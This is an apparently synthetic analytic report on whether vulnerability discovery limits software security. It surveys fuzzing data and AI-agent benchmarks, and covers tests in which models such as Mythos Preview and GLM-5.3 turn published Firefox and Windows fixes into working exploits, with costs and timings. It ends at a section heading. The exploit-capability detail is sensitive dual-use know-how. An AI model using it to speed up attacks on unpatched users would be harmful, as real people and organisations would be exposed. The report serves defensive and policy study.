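The average flaw survived for 1,501 days, or about four years. In Chromium, the open-source code behind the Chrome browser, the average was about two years, and in OpenSSL it was about seven. Lifetimes roughly followed an exponential distribution, which means a flaw's chance of being fixed in the coming year doesn't depend on its age. For an average lifetime of 1,501 days, that chance is about one in five. These figures cover only flaws that somebody eventually fixed.

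Most of that two-year period seems to have passed before anyone reported the flaw. From 2020 to 2023, Chrome's developers took a median of 50 days to fix flaws reported by outsiders, according to *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI agents' abilities and of public vulnerability records.

Discovery can be slow without being the bottleneck. Finding a flaw three years sooner protects users only if an attacker would have used it in those three years and maintainers can cope with the earlier reports.

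The average age of flaws when they were fixed also rose by about 43 days a year. Alexopoulos and colleagues thought that programmers were probably adding flaws about as fast as they fixed them while the code as a whole grew older. A more encouraging explanation is that developers were removing flaws faster than they added them, leaving a growing share of old ones, but the researchers thought this unlikely because the whole distribution of ages had stretched while keeping its shape. In Chromium and some other projects, however, the code aged faster than the flaws did, which may mean that its oldest parts were becoming safer.

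### How often two people find the same flaw

Two studies from 2017 gave different rates of rediscovery. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart of RAND, a US research institute, estimated that other people find about 5.7% of privately held zero-days each year, a figure that Lbath and colleagues cite. Herr, Schneier and Morris found that 15% to 20% of flaws were rediscovered within a year.

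The difference probably comes from the samples. Ablon and Bogart studied flaws that somebody was keeping secret for use in attacks. People who build exploits have good reason to prefer flaws that others are unlikely to find. A second finder who also kept quiet wouldn't have shown up in the study's data, so the true rate of rediscovery could be higher.

Herr, Schneier and Morris used records of flaws that people had reported to the developers of browsers, Android and OpenSSL. Many people search this software, often with the same tools and for the same rewards, and the developers notice when two of them report the same flaw. The resulting rediscovery rate is a better guide to how likely someone else is to find a reported flaw during an embargo, but it probably overstates that risk for a flaw that took an expert months to find.

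If the chance that someone else finds the same vulnerability is 5.7% a year, the chance of it happening during a 90-day embargo is about 1.4%. At 15% to 20% a year, it is 4% to 5%, or more if second discoveries tend to come soon after the first. At either rate, a 90-day embargo looked fairly safe.

The choice of rate matters much more to Rescorla's argument against reporting flaws. If secret attacks do as much damage as public ones, reporting a flaw is worthwhile only when the chance that an attacker will find it is above 50%. Rescorla assumed that anyone who rediscovers a flaw is an attacker. On that assumption, the chance for software that stays in use for five years is about 25% at the RAND rate and 56% to 67% at the higher rates, so reporting would be worthwhile at the higher rates but not at the RAND rate.

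### How slow repair and installation were

Software companies seem to have taken about as long to fix vulnerabilities as their deadlines allowed. The Zero Day Initiative, a programme that passes researchers' findings on to vendors, gives them 120 days to produce a fix. Lbath and colleagues sampled 1,417 of its advisories and found that, among flaws that vendors fixed, the median time from report to fix was between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 onwards. Repair would be the bottleneck only if vendors had a constant backlog. The figures are consistent with that, but also with vendors having spare staff and no reason to hurry.

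Some flaws remained, at least in part, after somebody had found, reported and apparently fixed them. Li and Paxson (2017) studied 4,080 security fixes, and about 7% of them, nearly 300, failed to remove the flaw completely.

Getting a good fix onto users' machines took even longer. Kotzias and colleagues (2019) found that a patch for client software (programs staff run on their own computers) could take more than six months to reach 90% of a company's machines. Automatic updates helped less than one might expect. Lbath and colleagues cite figures for 8.4 million vulnerable machines, where silent updates reached half the machines in 27 days, compared with 41 days when users had to install the update themselves.

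In 2018 and 2019, attackers were first seen using a flaw an average of 63 days after its patch was released, according to the security company Mandiant. By 2023 the average was only five days. A company that took six months to install a patch was exposed for most of that time in both periods. If defenders had found twice as many flaws, the company would mainly have had twice as many patches to install late.

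Other attackers used flaws before any patch existed. Bilge and Dumitraş (2012) found that zero-day attacks went on for an average of 312 days before the flaw became public. That average excludes attacks nobody ever noticed, so the real figure may be higher.

Combining this with the RAND rate gives a rough estimate of what defenders could have achieved by searching more. The estimate assumes that the RAND rate applies to these flaws and rises in proportion to effort. At 5.7% a year, the chance that somebody else finds the attacker's flaw within 312 days is about 5%. Doubling the rate of discovery would raise that chance to about 10%, so roughly nine in ten of these attacks would still have lasted that long. To interrupt half of them, defenders would have needed to find such flaws about 14 times as fast. Before AI agents, nobody could have hired enough skilled people to do that.

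### Fuzzing as an earlier case of cheap discovery

Software could already find some kinds of flaw with hardly any human help. Around 2016, open-source projects began to widely use fuzzers that track which parts of a program each input reaches. The fuzzer randomly changes an input, such as by flipping one bit, and runs the program on it. If the program crashes, the fuzzer reports a bug. If the input reaches code that no earlier input had reached, the fuzzer keeps it and changes it further. Over millions of runs, the inputs reach deeper into the program.

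Google's OSS-Fuzz service runs such fuzzers continuously on important open-source projects, and a system called syzbot does the same for the Linux kernel. The fix rates for flaws they report can be compared with those for Project Zero, whose researchers report far fewer flaws and find them largely through their own expertise.

| Programme | Reports sent | Number fixed | Share fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
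| OSS-Fuzz, 2016–2020 | 23,907 | 16,952 within 90 days | 71% |
| syzbot, 2019–2023 | 8,387 | 2,168 within 90 days | 26% |
| Project Zero, 2019–2021 | 376 | 351 by February 2022 | 93% |

The OSS-Fuzz figures come from *An Empirical Study of OSS-Fuzz Bugs* (Ding and Le Goues, 2021), and Lbath and colleagues compiled the others. Project Zero's share includes fixes that took longer than 90 days. OSS-Fuzz's share is 78% when counted the same way.

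OSS-Fuzz has several advantages over syzbot. Projects choose to take part, and their own developers write the small piece of code that connects the fuzzer to the program. Each report comes with an input that triggers the bug and a list of recent changes that could have caused it, and the service later checks whether the fix worked. The fuzzers found half of the bugs within five days of the change that introduced them, when the programmer probably still remembered writing the code. Half of the fixes then took less than six days.

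Being able to reproduce a bug made the biggest difference to whether it was fixed. Ding and Le Goues found that developers had fixed 88% of the bugs that a test input triggered reliably, but only 14% of those it triggered intermittently. They suspected that some of the intermittent ones weren't faults in the software. For example, a program might have timed out because the test machine was busy.

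Kernel bugs can be particularly hard to reproduce. In one project that fuzzed enterprise versions of Linux, only 41 of the 132 bugs were reproducible. Lbath and colleagues class syzbot's output as bulk reports to outside maintainers, who have to handle them alongside their other work. In an earlier study, the syzbot bugs that kernel developers did fix took a median of 38 days, which is not especially slow.

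Project Zero sent only two or three reports a week. Its specialists had already checked each flaw, judged it serious and explained it, and each report came with a disclosure deadline. Lbath and colleagues warn that the three programmes also differ in the software they test and in the severity and age of the flaws they find, so the way they report them can't explain the whole gap.

A low share of bugs fixed doesn't by itself show that repair was the bottleneck, because the doubling test depends on the number of fixes. OSS-Fuzz led to about 3,800 fixes a year within 90 days, compared with about 117 for Project Zero. Thousands of bugs had gone unfixed because nobody had found them, and developers fixed most of them once they were found.

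Most of these bugs were less serious, however. About half mainly let someone crash a program or make it hang. Only 438, or 2%, allowed the kind of out-of-bounds write that made the picparse flaw dangerous, and developers fixed these in a median of 2.8 days. Ding and Le Goues could link only 98 of the 23,907 bugs to a CVE record. A large increase in discovery therefore added very few records to the public catalogue, so CVE counts are a poor guide to how much people were finding before 2024.

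The bugs also came in bursts. A project might get few reports for months and then a large batch, perhaps because the fuzzer had reached a new part of the program. Developers who could keep up with the average number of reports might still be overwhelmed for a few weeks, and Ding and Le Goues recommend warning them in advance.

### Why fuzzing did not finish the job

If fuzzing had cleared out the old flaws, the average age of fixed flaws should have jumped at first, as fuzzers found old ones, and then dropped as they began to catch new ones within days. Alexopoulos and colleagues looked for this pattern in the Linux kernel by comparing memory-related flaws, which fuzzers are good at finding, with all the others. The average ages of the two groups followed much the same trend up to 2020.

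One reason may be that most bugs found by fuzzers never get a CVE record and so weren't in the data. By then kernel developers had fixed more than 3,000 bugs found by syzkaller, the fuzzer behind syzbot. Another reason may be that fuzzing a program once doesn't find all its bugs. For example, a researcher reported a batch of flaws in the kernel's code for USB devices in 2017 and another in 2019. A different team then simulated USB devices in a new way and found still more flaws in versions that others had already fuzzed heavily.

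More computing power was a poor substitute for new methods like these. Böhme and Falk (2020) found that twice as many machines will find the same bugs in half the time, but that finding more new bugs in the same time takes exponentially more machines. Suppose that 100 machines find ten new bugs in a day, and that each additional bug requires doubling the number of machines. Finding 11 bugs in a day then takes 200 machines, and finding 20 takes 102,400. (The numbers are invented.)

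This happens because fuzzers first find the bugs that random inputs trigger easily. Each remaining bug needs a rarer input, so the fuzzer has to try many more inputs to find it. Anderson's model shows the same diminishing return. By this reasoning, cheaper computing would have produced only slow gains for fuzzing. An AI agent that reads the code is closer to the new way of simulating USB devices, since it may easily find a bug that random inputs would almost never trigger.

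### Which claim the record supports

Claim (a), that discovery limited how many flaws became known, has good support for the years before 2024. People found many more flaws when they searched OpenSSL harder and when fuzzing became easy. Developers also fixed most of the flaws they learned about when they had asked for the reports and could easily reproduce the flaws. The exception is the Linux kernel, where syzbot was producing reports faster than developers dealt with them years before AI agents did the same elsewhere.

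Claim (b), that discovery limited how secure systems were, holds at best for products like Chrome, whose developers fix flaws within weeks and send out updates automatically. It doesn't fit a company that takes six months to install a patch. If the RAND rate is about right, doubling the effort spent looking for vulnerabilities wouldn't have stopped many zero-day attacks either.

Claim (c), that discovery limited attackers, remains largely untested because none of these researchers could watch attackers search for flaws, and their data leave out attackers who had none. A flaw that works for 312 days can be used against many victims, so an attacker who had one may not have needed a second.

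## Tests of AI agents at finding and fixing vulnerabilities

Before AI agents, researchers could count the flaws people found but not the ones they missed. A controlled test uses flaws the testers already know about, so they can count the missed ones too.

### How a test is built

To turn picparse into a test, researchers would take the last version before the volunteers added the size check and put it on an isolated machine where an agent can read the code, build the program and run it. The agent has to produce an image that makes picparse crash. A script then opens that image in both the old and fixed versions. If only the old version crashes, the agent has triggered the right flaw.

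To test whether the agent can fix the vulnerability, the researchers give it the crashing image and ask for a patch. The script checks that the image no longer causes a crash and that ordinary images still open. Nobody has to read the patches, so the researchers can run thousands of attempts.

A model may score well on old flaws partly because it read about them and their fixes during training. OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that in a test of building attacks, the company's newest model at the time scored 100% on older flaws but 39% on flaws from the previous three months. The newer flaws may also have been harder. Some testers plant new flaws so that the model can't have read about them in training.

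Tests also contain far more flaws per file than real software does. Suppose a hypothetical agent flags 80% of flawed files and wrongly flags 5% of sound ones. Its warnings would be right 94% of the time in a test where half the files are flawed, but less than 2% of the time in software where one file in a thousand is flawed. An agent that has to trigger each flaw before reporting it avoids most of these false alarms, but some flaws are hard to trigger.

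Tests can also make agents look worse than they are. An agent that finds a different, real flaw usually gets no credit for it.

### DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA, the US military's research agency, organised the largest test with planted flaws. In the final of its AI Cyber Challenge in August 2025, systems built by seven teams had about 143 hours to find and fix flaws without human help. Zhang, Park and colleagues analysed the results in *SoK: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge* (2026), using the organisers' records and the teams' code.

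The organisers planted 63 flaws across 48 tasks drawn from 24 open-source projects. Some tasks covered a whole program and others only a recent change to one. Zhang and colleagues later ran ordinary fuzzing under good conditions and found 34 of the 63. The teams' systems found 22 of the 29 that fuzzing missed, largely because language models could work out what input the code expected. Fifteen of those 22 were in tasks that pointed to a recent change, which narrowed the search. Together, the teams patched 43 of the 63 flaws.

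The systems also found 25 real, unplanted flaws in ten projects and patched 12 of them. Each team could spend $85,000 on computing and $50,000 on language models, though none used its full allowance. Zhang and colleagues say the budgets came to hundreds of dollars per challenge.

The final scores depended heavily on engineering. One task, based on the network tool Wireshark, needed about a terabyte of disk space and probably disabled two teams' systems for much of the contest. Zhang and colleagues think a system that reliably combined ordinary fuzzing with a basic patching agent would have finished in the top three. The results therefore probably understate what the models of 2025 could do.

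A smaller part of the contest tested triage. The organisers sent out 13 warnings from code-scanning tools, of which eight were valid. Two systems judged all 13, and one got ten right and the other nine. Calling every warning valid would have got eight right, so this is weak evidence that AI could take over triage in 2025.

### Current results on finding flaws

The CyberGym benchmark tests AI agents on 1,507 known flaws in 188 software projects. In its main version, the agent gets the code and a written description of the flaw, and has to write an input that triggers it. *CyberGym* (Wang et al., 2026) reported a best success rate of about 20%. Scores have since risen so far that the security company depthfirst considers the difference between 90% and 95% hard to interpret. Its *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1* attributes some of the remaining failures to faults in the test, such as a description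 that doesn't match the flaw.

The main version of CyberGym tests validation, since the agent starts with a description. A harder version leaves the description out. *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (Galea Curmi and Wilde, 2026) reports an October 2026 test of 21 flaws without descriptions, though each model was told which file to look in. Composer-2.5 found 17, GPT-5.5 found 14, GLM-5.1 found eight and the small model Gemma-4-31B found four. Given a map of how the program's functions call each other, each model found one or two more.

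Galea Curmi and Wilde's main experiment was closer to a real search. It used code with unpublished flaws, from a service that passes requests to language models. They tested 24 combinations of a model and a harness, the software that gives the model its tools and instructions. Each model searched about 150 files and rechecked its own findings in a separate session. A model from a different family reviewed the remaining findings, and a final step tried to trigger each flaw.

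Of the security reports that DeepSeek V4 Pro kept after rechecking, 94.5% proved true, the highest rate among the 24 models. The worst model's reports were true 65.5% of the time. DeepSeek V4 Pro is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and run it. The project's maintainers didn't judge the reports, and might regard some of the flaws as acceptable risks.

DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most accurate model, found about 50 real flaws per run, while GLM-5.3 found 121, with 15% of its reports false. Rechecking discards true reports along with false ones. Later review found that 680 of the 1,232 reports the models explicitly rejected were true, although many repeated flaws that the same model had already reported.

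These results also give some idea of how often different AI models find the same flaws. The 24 combinations found 265 security flaws, of which only 38 (14%) were found by just one model. This overlap supports the shorter disclosure deadlines of Anthropic and Project Zero. But the most productive model found only 60% of the total in two runs, so a defender who relied on it would have missed 105 flaws that an attacker might find with another model.

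The bugs that different models find may overlap less on harder targets. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries* (2026) describes a search for unknown bugs in the core of Windows without access to its source code. The system replayed every reported crash on fresh machines. The leading closed models found 25 to 116 distinct bugs each, and the three open-weight models found 13 to 19. For 77 of 110 findings of previously unknown bugs, another model had already inspected the same function but never reported a bug in it.

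### Current results on repair

PatchEval tests how well AI systems repair published flaws in Python, JavaScript and Go programs. For 230 of the flaws, it provides a working copy of the program, an attack that the patch must stop and tests of the program's normal functions. In *PATCHEVAL*, Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2025) found that the best system fixed 53 of the 230, or 23%. Together, the models fixed 98, but only five were fixed by every model.

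Lbath and colleagues report that by July 2026, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 81% to 84% on a revised version called PatchEval-Verified, and the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Flash had scored 80%. The revision may explain part of the rise. Memorization could also explain some of it, since PatchEval draws on flaws from 2015 to 2025 whose fixes are public.

### Why a patch can pass the tests and still be wrong

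The picparse test image is 65,536 pixels wide and 65,537 high. If an agent's patch refuses any image more than 65,535 pixels wide, the test image no longer causes a crash, ordinary photographs still open, and the patch passes. But an attacker can still trigger the overflow just by changing the dimensions to 65,535 pixels wide and 65,538 high. The patch also rejects a harmless panorama 100,000 pixels wide and 100 high.

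Zhang and colleagues measured how often experts reject patches that pass automatic checks. They gave two agents the 63 planted flaws from DARPA's contest, along with inputs that triggered them. The agents were Anthropic's general-purpose Claude Code and a simple patching agent from the winning team's system. Claude Code produced patches that passed every automatic check for 53 flaws, but experts who read them rejected the patches for 20 of those, or 38%. The other agent's patches passed for 57 flaws, and the experts rejected them for 26, or 46%.

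Some of the rejected patches stopped an endless loop by adding an arbitrary limit instead of removing its cause. Another fixed a crash in an image library but produced the wrong colours along edges, and one introduced a memory leak. The contest's two highest-scoring systems did better, with about 16% and 21% of their patches wrong. The more accurate systems generally tried several inputs that triggered the bug, fuzzed the program again after patching it, or used a model to critique the patch.

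*On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (Le, Shi and Xing, 2026) adds tests, for 112 real bugs, of whether a patch respects the original developers' design. Models' patches often stopped the attack under ideal conditions, but success rates fell noticeably when the researchers changed how they ran the test.

The security company 1Password chose six recently published flaws whose fixes needed changes in several places. It had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 make 6,480 attempts to fix them, and excluded 400 in which the model appeared to look up the official patch. 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) classifies the remaining 6,080:

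| Result | Share of patches |
|---|---|
| Fixed the flaw and changed nothing else that mattered | 26.0% |
| Fixed the flaw but wrongly changed how the program behaves | 20.1% |
| Left the flaw in place, added a new one, or both | 53.9% |

1Password had expected more than 67% of the patches to be clean fixes. Even when the prompts contained correct information, only 31% were clean. When the prompts contained deliberately wrong information about the cause or the remedy, 15% were clean. More than a third of the patches that did fix the flaw were fragile, because they blocked the known route to the dangerous code but left the code itself in place.

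The gap between 1Password's 26% and PatchEval's 80% or more probably has several causes. 1Password picked difficult flaws, used default settings and cost limits that may have limited the models' performance, and looked for faults that PatchEval's tests could miss. Its sample was also small, at six flaws, and success varied widely between them. Neither test included the strongest models of late 2026. Together, the results suggest that agents can now fix many routine flaws, but that passing a test is much weaker evidence that a fix works when the fix involves several parts of a program.

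AI-written patches can also introduce vulnerabilities when the task isn't about security. Llama 3.3 introduced nearly nine times as many new vulnerabilities as human developers on more than 20,000 ordinary programming problems, according to *How Safe Are AI-Generated Patches?* (2025). The usual tests for an ordinary bug fix wouldn't have checked for these flaws. Llama 3.3 is now old, so the result is weak evidence about current models.

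### What it costs to check a patch

An attempt in 1Password's study cost an average of $2.11 with GPT-5.5 and $2.81 with Opus 4.8. If both models succeeded 26% of the time, a clean patch cost roughly $8 to $11. That pays for about four patches, and 1Password didn't count the cost of working out which one is clean.

Zhang and colleagues give the best figures for comparing the cost of generating patches with the cost of checking them. Running the two agents on the 63 planted flaws cost $120 and $222. Checking each agent's patches by hand took a person-week, or about 45 minutes for each flaw with a patch that had passed the automatic checks. At the $100 to $250 an hour that Pesoli and colleagues assumed for an expert, a 40-hour week costs $4,000 to $10,000, so checking the patches cost roughly 20 to 80 times as much as generating them.

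A model could do some of this reading. Lbath and colleagues report that an AI judge agreed with a careful human reading 85% of the time in one benchmark of fixes for published flaws. The usefulness of such a judge depends on how many of the patches are good. If it is wrong about 15% of good patches and 15% of bad ones, and 26 patches in 100 are good, it accepts 22 good ones and 11 bad ones, so a third of those it accepts are bad. If 80 are good, it accepts 68 good ones and only three bad ones. An AI judge of this quality is therefore least reliable on difficult flaws, where fewer patches are good and maintainers most need help.

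### When agents began to work unaided

Lbath and colleagues used AI agents to search about 53,000 papers, company reports and other sources for the first time that AI did each task on real software. Two of the researchers checked every step of the timeline. They counted an agent as working unaided if somebody gave it a target and it did everything else. To match an expert, its results had to be right as often as an expert's, or about nine times in ten where nobody had published an expert's rate.

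| Task | Unaided, with most results right | Unaided, as accurate as an expert |
|---|---|---|
| Finding flaws and showing that they are real | June 2025 | August 2025 |
| Writing patches and checking them | October 2025 | September 2026 |

In 2024, models mostly carried out single steps that people had designed, such as drafting a fix for a scanner's warning. A few agents could already plan a whole search, but people set up each target. By June 2025, an agent from the company XBOW was working unaided, and companies running reward programmes judged 72% of its 886 closed reports to be genuine. Two months later, an agent that searched Android apps confirmed 97% of the zero-days it reported. Agents based on open-weight models reached the same accuracy in October 2026, though that date is based on the DeepSeek result from a single codebase.

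AI agents began repairing vulnerabilities later than they began finding them. By October 2025, open-source projects had adopted 72 security fixes from Google's CodeMender agent. The main evidence that agents can repair flaws as accurately as experts comes from OpenAI's Defense Factory, a repair service for partner organisations, where people later withdrew only 0.53% of the fixes. This measure tends to overstate accuracy, because people withdraw a patch when it breaks something but may never notice one that leaves part of the flaw open.

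Evidence that AI could match experts at repairing vulnerabilities came 13 months after evidence that it could match them at finding vulnerabilities. Lbath and colleagues think this delay probably reflects how rarely anyone reports whether patches are correct. By mid-2025, models working under closer human direction were already writing patches as accurately as experts. A crash is usually enough to show that a flaw is real, but judging a patch requires somebody who understands what the program is supposed to do. Most of the evidence on agents checking their own patches comes from the companies that built the agents. Counting only reports with details that outsiders can check moves the date for unaided patch checking from October 2025 to September 2026.

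These rates also don't count the flaws that agents missed, because nobody knows how many there were. An agent that reports ten real flaws and misses a thousand is still rated as accurate.

### What tests can say about a bottleneck

Controlled tests measure how often an agent succeeds at a task and what each attempt costs. They don't measure how much work each step from finding a flaw to installing its fix can handle, which one also needs to know to identify a bottleneck. CyberGym doesn't include maintainers who have other work to do, and PatchEval doesn't include the organizations, such as hospitals, that have to install the patches. Even perfect scores on both wouldn't show whether finding twice as many flaws makes anyone safer.

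Test results can still help estimate how the capacity of a later step might change. When discovery doubled to 16 reports a month, the picparse volunteers had only 12 hours left for repairs, enough for two fixes and part of a third. Suppose they review AI-written patches instead of writing their own, each review takes 45 minutes, and they always recognise a bad patch. They complete four fixes a month if 26% of the patches are good, spending nearly three hours on reviews per fix, and about 12 if 80% are good, spending less than an hour per fix.

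At the lower rate, repair is still the bottleneck, though it is faster than before. At the higher rate, the volunteers almost keep up with twice as many reports and spend more time checking them than fixing flaws. Which case applies depends on how many patches pass careful review, and current estimates differ by a factor of three.

The estimate is optimistic because it assumes that a fresh attempt at a difficult flaw is as likely to succeed as an attempt at an easy one. It also leaves out the steps after the volunteers accept the patch, when the scanner manufacturer has to adapt it and the hospital has to install it. The tests here measured neither step.

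## Tests of AI agents at building attacks, and how fast the ability spreads

A published patch shows attackers where the flaw was, so the danger to users who haven't installed it depends on how quickly attackers can turn the patch into a working exploit. AI agents have made that process much faster, and within months the ability spread from a model available only to selected organisations to one that anyone can download.

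### Why users could afford to patch slowly

An attacker who starts from the picparse patch knows that a flaw exists, that the maintainers thought it worth fixing, and that it is close to the lines they changed, whereas someone searching for a new flaw may read a whole program and find nothing. The attacker still has to work out what triggers the flaw and how to gain control with it. For a product like Windows, whose source code is secret, the attacker has to do this by studying the compiled program.

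Writing an exploit for a patched flaw used to take experts weeks. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) notes that the WannaCry attack of 2017 began 59 days after Microsoft released the relevant patch, and that a public exploit for the Citrix Bleed flaw took about two weeks in 2023. It also cites a 2020 Mandiant analysis in which 16 of 25 flaws took a month or more to exploit. A company that installed patches within a month could expect to be ahead of many attackers, though Mandiant's later figures suggest that this margin had mostly disappeared by 2023, before AI agents could write such exploits.

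Attackers, then, had enough N-days but too few people who could build exploits for them. If AI supplies that skill cheaply, every flaw that defenders find and fix becomes more useful to attackers until users install the patch.

### Anthropic's test on Firefox and Windows

Xiao and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, gave six models 18 security fixes to Firefox's JavaScript engine, which runs the programs in web pages. The models could see the changed code and run the versions from before and after each fix, but had no internet access. They first had to crash the old version without crashing the new one, then turn a crash into an exploit that read a secret from a file JavaScript should never be able to reach.

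A second test used 21 Windows flaws that let an ordinary user of a machine take full control of it. Microsoft had patched them too recently for the models to have read about them in training. In both tests, each model got three attempts at each flaw. The table compares Mythos Preview with Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's best public model in the test.

| Task | Opus 4.8 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
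| Crash the Firefox engine (18 flaws) | 11 | 14 |
| Build a working exploit for it | 2 | 8 |
| Crash Windows (21 flaws) | 15 | 18 |
| Take full control of Windows | 0 | 8 |

One model was much better than the other at building exploits, though the two were fairly close at causing crashes. A benchmark that only tests whether a model can cause a crash, as CyberGym does, would miss most of this difference.

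Mythos Preview built its first Firefox exploit in just under an hour and all eight in about 12 hours. These times count only the fastest attempt at each flaw, so an attacker would have to run many agents at once to match them. The fixes had been in Mozilla's public code for a median of 19 days before users got them. The eight Windows exploits cost $15,700 in total, or about $2,000 each. Windows Autopatch, a service that updates companies' machines automatically, typically takes seven days to offer a patch to 90% of them and doesn't force a restart until day 11.

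Mythos Preview failed on more than half of the flaws, but an attacker needs only one working exploit. If it succeeds with eight in 18 fixes, and each attempt is independent, it has about a 95% chance of building at least one exploit from a release with five such fixes. Fifteen of the 18 fixes in the test came from a single Firefox release.

Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 Windows flaws as less likely or unlikely to be exploited. Mythos Preview caused a crash with 13 of those 14, and took full control using one rated unlikely. Companies that use such ratings to decide which patches to delay may therefore be delaying the wrong ones.

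The test was easier than a real attack. The Firefox engine ran on its own, without the browser's other defences, and the Windows exploits work only for someone who can already run programs on the machine. Anthropic also switched off the safeguards that normally stop its public models from helping with attacks, so the results show what the models can do rather than what customers could get them to do.

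### Epoch AI's test on the whole browser

In October 2026 the research organisation Epoch AI tested GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, against the complete Firefox browser. The model had to build a web page that would read a file from a visitor's computer and send it to the attacker as soon as the page loaded. An attacker could use such a page to steal saved passwords or the cookies that keep someone logged in. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 succeeded against all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October, using only information that was public when each came out.

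Anthropic had told its models which fix to study. GLM-5.3 had to find the useful fixes itself among all the changes Mozilla had published but not yet shipped. KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026) points out that Mozilla describes its security fixes as ordinary improvements. The model had up to 48 hours for each version, and its fastest success took 12 hours.

Each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing. But Epoch AI spent more than $100,000 in total on its Firefox work, including early experiments and building a realistic offline test environment. That averages at least $17,000 for each of the six versions. An attacker who kept going would spend closer to $1,000 per attack, since most of the preparation is needed only once.

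In the attacks on the most recent Firefox versions, GLM-5.3 needed more than a flaw taken from a published fix. It also needed a separate, unpublished flaw to get past the browser's remaining protections. Hiding fixes until their release would therefore have removed only part of what those attacks used. Epoch AI told Mozilla about the unpublished flaw, and Mozilla fixed it in version 159. The six successes are therefore weaker evidence about the next Firefox version than they look, since it is unclear whether GLM-5.3 could find a replacement.

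Similar attempts on Chrome failed, although Epoch AI spent about another $100,000 on them. Ament and colleagues don't find this very reassuring, since attempts with better instructions or a stronger open-weight model might succeed.

Firefox and Chrome now ship updates every week, which is fast for the industry but still leaves time for an attack that takes a day or two to prepare. Ament and colleagues recommend keeping security fixes out of public code until they are ready to ship. A phone maker that builds someone else's library into its product can't benefit in the same way, because the library's maintainers have to publish their fix before the phone maker can adopt it.

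### From a working exploit to a usable attack

Xiao and colleagues' tests left out finding targets, delivering the exploit and avoiding detection. How much of this work an attacker has to do depends on the goal. Someone collecting passwords with a malicious web page mainly has to attract visitors, while someone who wants to lock up a hospital's records has to get from one computer to the servers that hold them.

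Simulated networks test that longer kind of attack. One, built for the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), has about 20 machines and requires a 32-step attack that would take an expert roughly 20 hours. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then got stuck. The security company Irregular later tried GLM-5.3 on 13 attacks with several stages. The model completed three of them at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

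GLM-5.3 was thus much less reliable at complete attacks than at building Firefox exploits. But a skilled criminal could use the model only for the exploit and do the other steps without it. AISI's networks also have no defenders who react to an intrusion and no penalty for setting off alarms, so those other steps are harder on real networks than in the tests.

### How far open-weight models are behind

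*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) explains that Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to selected partners in April 2026, and that the model's ability to build exploits was one of the main reasons. The restriction gives defenders a head start only until somebody releases an equally capable model without such limits.

GLM-5.3 came out about four months later. Z.ai had deliberately trained it to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Blanco's *GLM-5.3* (2026) reports a comparison in which the model built working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts (12%), compared with 56 (14%) for Mythos Preview. The difference could easily be due to chance.

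By August, though, Anthropic had a newer restricted model, Mythos 5. Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters that, by Z.ai's own figures, GLM-5.3 scored slightly higher than Mythos 5 on CyberGym, at 84.5% against 83.8%. On ExploitBench, which tests building attacks, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% against 78.0% for Mythos 5. GLM-5.3 had therefore roughly caught up with April's closed model at building exploits, but it still trailed Mythos 5.

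Other researchers estimate the lag by asking how long ago the best closed models performed as well as a new open-weight one.

| Source | Open-weight model | What the test measured | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | 70 short security tasks | 4 |
| AISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | The same tasks | 5 |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Attacks on simulated networks | Just under 7 |
| Lee and Barry | GLM-5.3 | Epoch AI's index of security ability | 6–7 |

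The last row comes from *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months* (Lee and Barry, 2026). GLM-5.3 was six or seven months behind even though it nearly matched a model only four months older. One likely explanation is that closed models improve unevenly. AISI counts Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, both from April, among the largest jumps it has seen. An open-weight model that falls just short of such a jump gets compared with the models from before it, which adds months to the estimate. GLM-5.3 could also be level with Mythos Preview on a single test of exploit-building but behind it on an index that covers more skills.

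Long attacks require planning over many steps as well as knowledge of security, which may be why AISI found a larger lag on its simulated networks. AISI is less confident in that result because it has fewer networks than short tasks. It also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so both estimates may slightly overstate the lag.

The true lag may be longer. In general ability, the gap between open and closed models is almost twice as large on private benchmarks as on public ones, according to *How far behind are open models*. Developers can train towards a public test, deliberately or not. If the same were true of security tests, a measured lag of four months would actually be nearly eight. Epoch AI's Firefox experiment is useful here because Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 before Mozilla released the versions tested, so the model can't have memorised the answers.

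Lbath and colleagues concluded from their timeline that open-weight models could work unaided within months of closed ones. But by their dates, open-weight models could find flaws as accurately as an expert only 14 months after closed models could. The later date is based on a test of DeepSeek V4 Pro, which had been available since about April, so much of the gap is the time it took for someone to run a suitable test and publish it.

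It isn't clear whether the lag is shrinking. AISI measured a lag of six to ten months for most of 2025 and four to seven in 2026. But Epoch AI's estimate of the lag in general ability, in *Open-weight models*, rose from about three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026. On 3 December 2026, Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* put the newest leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, 93 days behind. Ament and colleagues had noted early signs that Kimi K3.1 Pro might be better than GLM-5.3 at building exploits.

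### Whether to restrict the strongest models

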